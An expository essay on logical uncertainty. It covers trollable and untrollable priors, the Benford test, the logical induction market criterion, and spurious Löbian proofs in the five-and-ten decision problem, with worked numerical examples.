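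The digits of π made a convenient example because the reasoner gave each parity a probability of 1/2. A better function might predict digits more accurately, but the adversary can always find some theorem B with a probability of at most 1/2 given A. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then calculate these probabilities and output "yes" above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would always stop, and it would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

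No program can do this. The trick that gives a program access to its own code also lets us write a sentence G that amounts to "the program answers 'no' to G".

- If the program answers "yes" to G, then G is false. Peano arithmetic can refute it by following the program's steps, so the program should have answered "no".
- If the program answers "no", then G is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it in the same way, so the program should have answered "yes".

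So a suitable B exists, and the adversary can find it by checking the theorems one at a time. After the update, the function still meets all three assumptions, so the adversary can search again. Weak non-dogmatism ensures that the reasoner never has to update on a statement it gave probability 0.

### Predicting the adversary doesn't help

Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), shows that the adversary can use every theorem in turn as B, without searching for those with a probability of at most 1/2. After the conditionals for B1 to Bn, the odds on A are the original odds multiplied by the probability, given A, that B1 to Bn are all true. These odds shrink to 0, because otherwise the function would give a positive probability to all the theorems being true together, which no computable coherent function does.

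Giving the reasoner far more computing power does not solve the problem. The odds still shrink to 0 even when the adversary lists theorems in a simple order that the reasoner has the means to predict, which one might expect to leave it little to update on. Demski concludes that the reasoner's author would have to give up computability, coherence, or the ability to become certain of a consistent pattern quickly enough.

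A reasoner can protect itself by proving the theorems before the adversary presents them. But if it decides what to prove by guessing what the adversary will say next, the adversary still determines which evidence the reasoner sees.

A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asks what would happen if the theorem prover always followed "if A then B" with "if not A then B". For the digits of π, the probability of A would go from 1/2 to 1/3 and back to 1/2, since the two conditionals together entail B. That seems harmless, but the result depends on the order in which the proofs arrive.

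### Asking who chose the theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a clever arguer selling a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie, but he can omit facts. If he says the box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, the buyer has some evidence for a diamond. But the buyer should also ask what the arguer has left out.

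Suppose the reasoner knows that the adversary will say "if A then the digit is odd" when a digit of π is odd, and "if A then the digit is even" when it is even. The chance of hearing "odd" is 1/2 whether or not A is true, so hearing it is no evidence about A. But either conditional has a 1/2 chance of being true if A is true, and is certain to be true if A is false. The reasoner goes wrong by updating on the conditional's truth instead of on the fact that the adversary said it.

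Someone at MIRI made a similar point to Demski, comparing the troll to a person who chooses which balls from a ball pit to show you. Demski agreed that a reasoner should account for the selection, but in 2016 he hadn't found a good way to model it.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem by updating on announcements. Demski set it out in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), and again with drawings in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). It changes Demski's own earlier prior, which builds a theory by drawing random sentences, in two ways. The process works like this:

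1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, throwing away any that contradict the earlier ones by a truth table alone. A program can always detect these contradictions, unlike those that the earlier prior excluded.
3. Treat the resulting list as the order in which someone announces truths. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere in the list.
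4. When the nth announcement turns out to be φ, update on "the nth sentence in the list is φ", instead of just on φ.

After each announcement, the reasoner imagines the rest of the list being drawn from μ. If S is still consistent with the announcements by truth table, the next draw is S with probability at least μ(S), so the probability of S can never fall below μ(S). Likewise, if not S is still consistent with them, the probability of S can never rise above 1 − μ(not S).

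For example, suppose A and "not A" have a weight of 0.1 each. B1 and its negation have 0.2 each, B2 and its negation have 0.1 each, and so on, halving each time. Compound sentences have so little weight that we can ignore them. The adversary announces "if A then B1", then "if A then B2", and continues down the list.

| Conditionals announced | P(A), updating on their truth | P(A), updating on their announcement |
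|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.214 |
| without end | falls to 0 | falls to 0.201 |

In the last column, the probability of A with one conditional is (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.6, or 1/3, because drawing A puts A in the list, drawing "not A" or "not B1" keeps it out, and drawing B1 leaves A with an even chance. The fourth conditional makes much less difference, because B4 and its negation have so little weight that the process will usually draw A or "not A" before either of them.

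The general proof of convergence uses the same idea. For any sentence S that the announcements never settle, there is a finite set of sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw S or "not S" before any unsettled sentence outside the set. The sentences in this set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements will have ruled out every combination they ever will. Later theorems can then affect S only through sentences outside the set, which the process will almost certainly not reach before S or "not S", so the probability of S hardly changes.

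The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic is eventually announced, the limit is fully coherent and gives them all probability 1. At every earlier stage, a program can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy. In the example, the chance that fifty draws leave A unsettled is at most 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000.

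### What the construction gives up

The floor under a sentence's probability can be extremely low. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level, because the weights add up to 1. For instance, fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a weight above 0.001. If A and its negation each had a weight of 0.001 in the example, and the B's shared the rest in the same proportions, the same series of conditionals would lower A's probability from 0.5 to about 0.006. That is above 0, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on A. The probabilities do still settle down eventually, while a trollable reasoner's may never do so.

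Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't learn that someone is selecting its evidence either. It still expects the next announcement to come from μ, however many conditionals the adversary uses against A. Another commenter calls this "a bit cheaty". The reasoner only checks truth tables, so it may also give positive probability to combinations that contradict the axioms until an announcement rules them out.

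Checking truth tables can take too long. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) notes that people are uncertain about very complicated combinations of "and", "or" and "not", but the prior leaves no room for this uncertainty. Appel tries to generalize the prior by drawing random programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, and discarding those that reject the true list. The reasoner could then learn patterns, such as that a certain program only outputs truths. But the proposal rests partly on informal arguments, and Appel adds that a correct rule may sometimes reject both a sentence and its negation, which would lead the reasoner to expect the rule to stop applying one day.

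Another way out is to stop requiring Bayesian updates on proofs. Demski had wanted them so that a reasoner would approve of its own later beliefs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), he decides that the reasoner only needs to trust those beliefs, meaning that if it learned its later probability for φ would be p, it would adopt p now. A reasoner that can't predict the results of its future computations can do this without updating by Bayes's rule. Logical inductors, whose probabilities also converge, don't update by Bayes's rule in general, and Demski still considers them the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

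### Two modules with the same starting probabilities

The two columns of probabilities in the table could belong to two modules that start from the same function. One updates on the truth of each theorem and the other on its announcement. Before the first announcement, they give every sentence the same probability, so any score taken then, including the falsity score, Brier score and rate of incoherence, must be the same for both.

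Suppose A is true. Both modules start with a Brier penalty of 0.25 on A. After four conditionals, the first module's penalty is 0.89 and the second's is 0.62. If the adversary continues, the first penalty approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.64. A judge can see this difference only by showing both modules a selected series of true theorems and rescoring the modules along the way. Demski's follow-up provides such a series. It uses every theorem in turn as B, which works against any function that meets his assumptions.

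The judge should do this even if nobody is likely to attack the module. Demski mainly worries that a reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to find proofs in a misleading order. A proof or disproof of A, if one exists, would eventually correct the error, but the user may have to act on the module's probability before then.

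## Can a function be judged by the statements proved so far?

No program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so no program could be the judge who knows them all. But a program can list the theorems by checking every possible proof in order of length. It will produce "1 + 1 = 2" early and harder results much later. A judge can then compare each new theorem with the probability that a module gave it before the program found a proof.

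The module then has to forecast what will be proved instead of what is true. For statements about particular digits of π, the two forecasts are the same because these statements are decidable. Undecidable sentences are never proved or disproved, so the judge needs another way to tell whether their probabilities are reasonable.

### Why one sentence is not enough

Suppose a module assigns every sentence a probability of 0 until a proof of it appears, and 1 from then on. The module eventually assigns 1 to every theorem, but its user learns only which sentences have been proved so far. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example in *Logical Induction* to show that being right about theorems eventually is too easy.

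A deadline for one sentence, or for any finite list of them, doesn't fix this, because the module's author can work out the answers in advance and write them into the program. So the judge should use an infinite sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly but that take longer and longer to settle. The first might take a day to settle, the second 10 days and the third 100. The judge asks for the probability of the nth sentence on day n, which for later sentences is long before the answer is known. No module can store infinitely many answers, so it can keep doing well only if it uses the sentences already settled to forecast the others.

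### First digits of enormous powers of three

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a definite test. The probabilities a module assigns should match how often similar questions have been true. A theory that considers only the final value of each probability misses this, because every final value is 0 or 1.

Their test uses Knuth's arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. The nth question is whether the number with n arrows starts with a 1. The answer is no for the first two numbers, and probably nobody will ever know the answer for the third.

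All these numbers are powers of 3, and there is a theorem about how often powers of 3 start with a 1. A number starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀(2). The base-10 logarithm of 3ᵏ is k log₁₀(3), or about 0.4771k. Since log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts of its multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the long run, the share of powers of 3 that start with a 1 is therefore log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103. Among the first twenty powers, six do. This is a case of Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

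A program passes the Benford test if it answers each question within a time limit and its probability for the nth question approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows. The limit can be very generous, but the numbers in the sequence eventually become too large to calculate within it, because each has one more arrow than the last. A program can pass simply by having 0.30103 written into it, so the test is interesting only for programs that have to find that value themselves.

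The argument also makes two assumptions that nobody has proved. One is that this thin selection of powers of 3 follows Benford's law, as the whole set does. The other is that no quick calculation does better than assigning every question a probability of 0.301. For instance, if the first digit were a 1 whenever n was divisible by 7, a good forecaster would give those questions a probability near 1.

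### Patterns that nobody can break down quickly

Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "irreducible pattern" for a set of questions in which no quick program can find such a rule. Every question in the set must have a proof or a disproof, and a program must be able to tell quickly which questions belong to the set. Now let any program W select some of the questions within the time limit. If it selects at least m of them, let r be the share of provable sentences among the first m. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if some constant c makes

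|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

true for every program W and every m from 3 upwards, where K(W) is the length of W in bits. So the selected questions must be true about as often as the rest, and the allowed difference shrinks as the selection grows. With c = 1 and a 10-bit program, it is about 0.15 after ten thousand questions and 0.016 after a million. Longer programs get more slack because there are more of them, and some will pick out a lucky streak by chance. The formula comes from a theorem about coin flips, the law of the iterated logarithm. If a coin with probability p decided which of the sentences were provable, the set would almost surely be an irreducible pattern with probability p.

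A program passes the generalized Benford test if, for every p, its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. The paper gives a program that passes. For each candidate probability, it searches for a short program X that selects a class of questions, including the one at hand, in which the share of true answers among the settled questions is close to the candidate. It also tries programs Y that select part of the class, and checks whether the share differs there. It then reports the candidate that best survives these checks. An insurer sets a premium in roughly the same way, by finding a group the customer belongs to and checking that no obvious subgroup has a different risk.

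Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program is too slow to be practical, and that they did not try to make its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Demski's random theories, by contrast, are coherent but can handle frequencies badly.

### Why not trust the programs with the best record?

A more familiar way to learn from settled questions is to let many programs make forecasts and give the most weight to those with the best logarithmic scores so far. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s uses this method. Each program starts with a weight that depends on its length, and Bayes's rule multiplies that weight by the probability the program gave to what happened. The weight therefore shrinks by a factor of e for each unit of logarithmic penalty. Since the score is strictly proper, one might expect the best forecasters to win.

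Judging a function by the statements proved so far may not work when answers arrive late. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of questions to show how hard it is to measure calibration, and this method fails on the same sequence. The first question asks whether a remote digit of π is even. The next 10 questions all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, the next 1,000 on a fourth, and so on. Nobody can predict the digits, so the right probability for each question is 0.5.

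Suppose three programs start with equal weight and always answer 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. They must forecast all the questions in a cluster before learning any of the answers, and the four digits turn out odd, odd, even and odd. The table gives each program's total logarithmic penalty.

| Cluster just settled | Answer | Always 0.5 | Always 0.9 | Always 0.1 | Weighted forecast for the next cluster |
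|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | false | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 10 questions | false | 7.6 | 25.3 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 questions | true | 76.9 | 35.9 | 231.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 questions | false | 770.1 | 2,338.4 | 336.8 | 0.10 |

The program that always gives the right probability never has the best total score. Each cluster has about nine times as many questions as all the earlier ones combined, so whichever of the other two programs guessed the latest digit correctly has the best total. The weighted forecast therefore swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

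Multiplying the weights counts one lucky guess about a digit as a thousand separate successes. This is like reinvesting the winnings from each bet in the next, which is fair when each answer arrives before the next question. Here all thousand answers arrive together, so a gambler would have had no winnings to reinvest. Starting with $1 and paying 50 cents a share, the gambler could have bought only two shares in total across the cluster, and would have won or lost $1.

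### A market in theorems

The logical induction criterion judges a function by how much money traders could make betting at its probabilities, instead of by scores. *Logical Induction* introduced the criterion in 2016, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty. The definition has four parts.

The first is a market, a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price Pₙ(φ) is the module's probability for φ on day n. At that price the module will buy or sell any number of shares in φ, each worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

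The second is the slow source of theorems, which the paper calls a deductive process. It supplies a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. For example, the set on day n could be every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The third is a class of traders. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, and the strategy can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. Two restrictions apply:

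- The trader must be efficiently computable, which means that its running time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.
- The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices. It can't buy a whole share at 60 cents and none at 60.01 cents, but it can buy less and less as the price rises from 60 to 70 cents.

The last part is a rule for when a trader has beaten the market. On any day, some of the trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The judge therefore considers every world that is still plausible, meaning every way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader's net worth in each world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world.

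Suppose a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net outlay of $2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is proved, the trader is 53 cents ahead in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead in worlds where it is false.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, so that it makes unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

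This rule also covers sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ has a proof. A trader who buys ten shares in φ for $2 and ten in ψ for $3 has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The judge counts the gain of at least $5 even though the shares will never pay out. This avoids the problem that unsettled bets caused for Dutch book arguments.

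### Buying theorems at sixty cents

Suppose a market always prices the nth theorem in some sequence at 0.6 on day n, and the theorem's proof arrives on day 2ⁿ. A trader can quickly write down the sequence but can't prove the nth theorem before day 2ⁿ either.

If the trader buys a share every day, each purchase will eventually make 40 cents, but the trader still doesn't exploit the market. By day 1,000,000 it has spent $600,000, and only 19 of its shares are in statements that have been proved. In some plausible worlds it has lost nearly all of it, and the possible loss keeps growing.

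A more patient trader buys one share, waits for the proof, and only then buys another:

| Theorem bought | Day of purchase | Day of proof | Lowest plausible net worth after purchase | Net worth after proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 2nd | 2 | 4 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 4th | 4 | 16 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 16th | 16 | 65,536 | $0.60 | $1.60 |

This trader never risks more than 60 cents and gains 40 cents with every proof, so its total profit grows without limit. It therefore exploits the market, and a market that behaves like this isn't a logical inductor. The same strategy works against any fixed price below $1. To meet the trading rules, the trader can buy a full share at 60 cents or less, half a share at 65 cents and nothing from 70 cents up.

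The gains come very slowly, though. The trader's next purchase is on day 65,536, and the statement it buys is not proved until a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. A cleverer trader could profit sooner, but the criterion only requires that the profit eventually grow without limit.

### How to build the prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market can withstand every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by combining all the traders into one and then finding prices at which the combination can hardly make any money:

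1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and ignore it if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. Whenever a copy with budget b is about to make trades that could lose more than b dollars in total, scale them down.
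3. Add the copies together, giving the copy of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The kth trader starts on day k, so the calculation is finite each day.
4. Set the day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world.

The combined trader can't lose more than $2, because the weighted budgets add up to that amount. A trader that exploited the market would have limited losses, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade freely. That copy has a fixed share in the combination, so the combined trader would also make unlimited gains. But the last step keeps the combined trader's total gains below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

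The prices needed in the last step exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous rule for moving the points of a solid cube within the cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point is a list of prices, and the rule raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The program searches for rational prices close enough to that list.

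For example, with a single sentence, suppose one trader has weight 3/4 and buys in proportion to how far the price is below 0.8, and another has weight 1/4 and does the same relative to 0.4. Each sells if the price is above its figure. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.75 × 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.25 × 0.3, which is the same amount. The combined trader therefore does nothing, so 0.7 is the price.

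Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance their orders. If their orders must instead change continuously with the price, they have to pass through zero somewhere near 50 cents, and that price balances them.

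### What follows from the criterion

Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could profit from the failure forever. From here on, we assume that the source of theorems eventually yields all the consequences of a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

For every sentence φ, a logical inductor's price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.7, a trader could buy a share at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and make 40 cents on every swing. Demski's adversary can keep a trollable reasoner's probabilities swinging forever, but it cannot do this to a logical inductor's.

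The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, a property called limit coherence. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes. If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limits for φ and ψ.

If an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are all refutable instead, it approaches 0. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. As n grows, the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1, even if running the program on that input would take until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of the three separate outputs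 may stay between $0 and $1, but their sum also approaches $1, so the prices reflect that exactly one of the outputs is correct before anyone knows which.

**Frequencies.** Suppose an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p. Roughly, this means that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select infinitely many of the sentences so that their long-run share of truths differs from p. For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If the first digits in the Benford test are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of the nth question approaches 0.301. A stronger version of this result considers only selections that put limited weight on questions whose answers are still pending. It covers the clusters of questions about π, where the price of each question approaches 0.5.

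**Calibration.** Take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and suppose the nth price is between a and b on infinitely many days. If the share of theorems among the sentences priced on those days converges, its limit is between a and b, inclusive. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The exact theorem gives partial weight to days when the price is near a or b.) For example, if infinitely many prices are near 0.8, about 80% of those sentences are true, provided the percentage converges.

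According to the paper, a module can easily fake calibration alone by giving 0.8 to some sentences it is sure of to offset mistakes elsewhere. A second theorem makes this harder. Under it, no selection rule based on the prices can find a lasting average difference between prices and truth, as long as someone can work out each selected answer in time for the next selected question.

**Non-dogmatism.** If the theory doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1, and if it doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0. Suppose φ is undecidable and its price fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but would own more and more shares. Since φ is true in some plausible world, the trader's net worth there would have no upper limit. By a related theorem, the limit for an unrefuted sentence is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly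 the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant.

These results apply to the consistency of arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of the full statement, which covers proofs of every length, is below $1.

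### What traders punish that a falsity score doesn't

The function that assigns probability 0 to every statement has a perfect falsity score. Treated as a market, it sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for $0, so a trader who takes one every day gains $1 a day. A module can't improve its position by halving its probabilities either, because traders will buy shares in the theorems it has underpriced. Like a proper scoring rule, the criterion penalizes a module for pricing truths too low as well as falsehoods too high.

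Traders can also profit from a misleading choice of true conditionals. In the earlier example, D was "the 10^100th digit of π is even", G was "N is prime", and the adversary gave "if D then not G" a probability of 0.99. Suppose it also gives "if D then G" a probability of 0. A trader can then buy one share in each conditional for 99 cents in total. If the digit is even, exactly one of the conditionals is true and the trader receives $1. If the digit is odd, both are true and the trader receives $2. The trader doesn't need to know the digit, or even what D and G are about. One such purchase makes a limited profit, but a market that kept mispricing conditionals in this way forever would lose without limit.

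The market's prices are tested against every efficient trading strategy, so no single list of weights determines which mistakes matter. One strategy may use only the rule that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price, while another uses a rule about prime numbers, and the market has to avoid being exploited by either. This protection doesn't extend to prices conditional on actions that an agent never takes, since those bets never pay out.

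### What no finite record can show

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, which lets a trader make a lot of money, but only once. An adversary could also set the prices for the first billion days, with a real logical inductor setting them from then on. The resulting market would still meet the criterion, even though anyone who used it during the first billion days would have relied on prices the adversary chose.

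A judge who has seen only the statements proved so far can't tell whether a module meets the criterion, because a logical inductor can set bad prices for any finite time and a market that has priced well so far may still go wrong later. The judge can measure how much particular traders have made so far, but the criterion doesn't specify how much profit is too much.

It would help to know how long to wait, but no program can calculate this in general. Suppose a computable function f gave, for each theorem φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ always stayed above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem, by running two searches at once:

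- Look for a proof of the sentence. If one turns up, the sentence is a theorem.
- For margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day later than f allows on which the price is still no higher than 1 minus the margin. If one turns up, the sentence isn't a theorem.

The first search succeeds for every theorem, and the second succeeds for every other sentence because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1. Running both would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic. No program can do that, so f can't exist.

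The construction is also extremely slow. The program may have to test many lists of prices, and for each one it has to check the combined trader's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. A hundred unrelated sentences have more than 10^30 combinations. Allowing only traders that run in, say, n² steps would make the market faster, but slower traders could then exploit patterns that take longer to find. "Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are not for practical use. It compares them to Solomonoff's predictor, which no program can run exactly but which has influenced practical methods for combining forecasts.

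Mathematicians often want a probability for a particular conjecture, but the theorems guarantee little about any single sentence before it is proved. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objects that this leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, mathematicians' reasons for believing a conjecture. He quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who says that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but most experts came to believe both. Corfield thinks analogies of this kind guide most decisions about what to work on.

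Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replies that a logical inductor will learn an analogy if an efficient program can write it as two sequences of sentences whose nth members are usually both true or both false. The price of each sentence then moves close to that of its partner, except where the market has a better way to predict it. If mathematicians have an efficient procedure for making good guesses, a trader can use it too, and the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as the guesses. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubts that many real analogies match up sentence by sentence, and Benson-Tilsen agrees.

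## How should a module treat actions that will not be taken?

If an agent never takes the ten dollars, nobody can settle a bet on what taking them would have paid, so a score based on truth can't be used to distinguish a good forecast of that payoff from a bad one. But the agent compares its estimates for all the actions before it chooses, so its choice depends partly on estimates that nobody will ever test.

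Misleading numbers needn't come from an adversary or a wealthy trader. An agent can arrive at them on its own, using only valid proofs.

### A proof that makes itself true

The agent in *Embedded Agency* spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "A()=5 → U()=x, and A()=10 → U()=y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and returns 5, even though the payoff program U() returns whatever A() returns, so returning 10 would give a higher payoff.

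This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can also prove, even though anyone who trusts its axioms will accept the statement for every P. As *Math for AI safety* points out, taking P to be a contradiction gives Gödel's result that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

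To prove the theorem, we suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". We then use the quining trick to write a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P".

1. If L has a proof, Peano arithmetic can check it, and so can also prove "L is provable". Combining this with L gives a proof of P. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
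2. Together with the assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then P", which is L. So L has a proof.
3. Since L has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves "L is provable", and combining this with L gives P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search is long enough to find it, and 5 is greater than 0, so the agent returns 5.
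2. The payoff is then 5, which makes the first half of P true. The agent doesn't return 10, which makes the second half true.
3. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

An agent that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one, following earlier work by Andrew Critch. It also uses a theorem to replace one of Critch's assumptions, about how long it takes to prove inside the system that a given proof is correct. Nobody seems to know in general how long the search must be. *Math for AI safety* lists an open problem about this, which is to determine how many symbols the proof of P may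 need when the proof of "if P is provable, then P" has k symbols.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

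### Valid proofs from a selective searcher

Slepnev made the five-and-ten agent's mistake easier to see by separating the agent from the program that finds its proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which he posted as cousin_it (2012), describes an agent that receives a proof and checks it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it received any information.) If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself.

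The searcher that supplies the proof goes through all possible proofs but looks for only one conclusion, "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5". If that sentence has a proof, the searcher finds it, and the agent checks it and takes the five, which makes the sentence true. Because a proof of the sentence would make it true in this way, Löb's theorem implies that it has a proof. The commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the searcher differs from an ordinary one only in ignoring natural proofs, such as the one that derives the payoff of 10 directly from the code.

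The hostile module in the five-and-ten case only asserted true conditionals, but this searcher proves them. Requiring a module to prove every claim therefore wouldn't protect its user.

Even a searcher that isn't malicious can find the spurious proof. Suppose someone adds a long calculation to the payoff program, which it must finish before returning 10. The natural proof that taking the ten returns 10 has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof can skip the calculation because it shows that the agent never triggers it. A searcher that tries the shortest proofs first may therefore find the spurious one.

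cousin_it adds that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the five because of a spurious proof and be right, so the proof would do no harm.

### Giving shorter proofs more weight

Proof length can help distinguish a natural proof from a spurious one when the natural proof is shorter. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes how Slepnev and Christiano used proof length to define a probability. They generate proofs at random, with longer ones less likely, and discard the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of a sentence "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. The probability of a payoff u given action a is the chance that a random arrow ends at "U()=u", given that it starts at "A()=a" and ends at some payoff.

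If the proofs leading to the different payoffs have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, and a proof of length L has weight w(L), the payoff with the first proof gets

w(L₁) / (w(L₁) + w(L₂) + …)

Suppose a natural proof that taking the ten pays $10 has weight 2^−20, and a spurious proof that it pays nothing has weight 2^−30. The natural proof then has 1,024/1,025 of the total weight, or about 0.999. For each action, the probabilities of the possible payoffs add up to 1. The true payoff of the action the agent takes has probability 1, because no valid proof leads from a true statement to a false one. The method doesn't divide by the probability of the action, so it can also assign probabilities to the payoffs of actions the agent never takes.

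The method fails if a proof that simulates the agent is shorter than the natural proof. Suppose the payoff program does a long calculation first, which reduces the weight of the natural proof to 2^−40. Spurious proofs of weight 2^−30 then outweigh it, and they can prove any payoff. If the agent considers payoffs of $0, $6 and $10, and each has a spurious proof of the same length, its estimate for taking the $10 is about $5.33, the average of the three. It would then choose its other action if that paid a certain $6.

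*Embedded Agency* warns that spurious proofs can be short, even when the agent examines many proofs and so takes a long time to simulate. They also don't get much longer when the payoff becomes harder to calculate.

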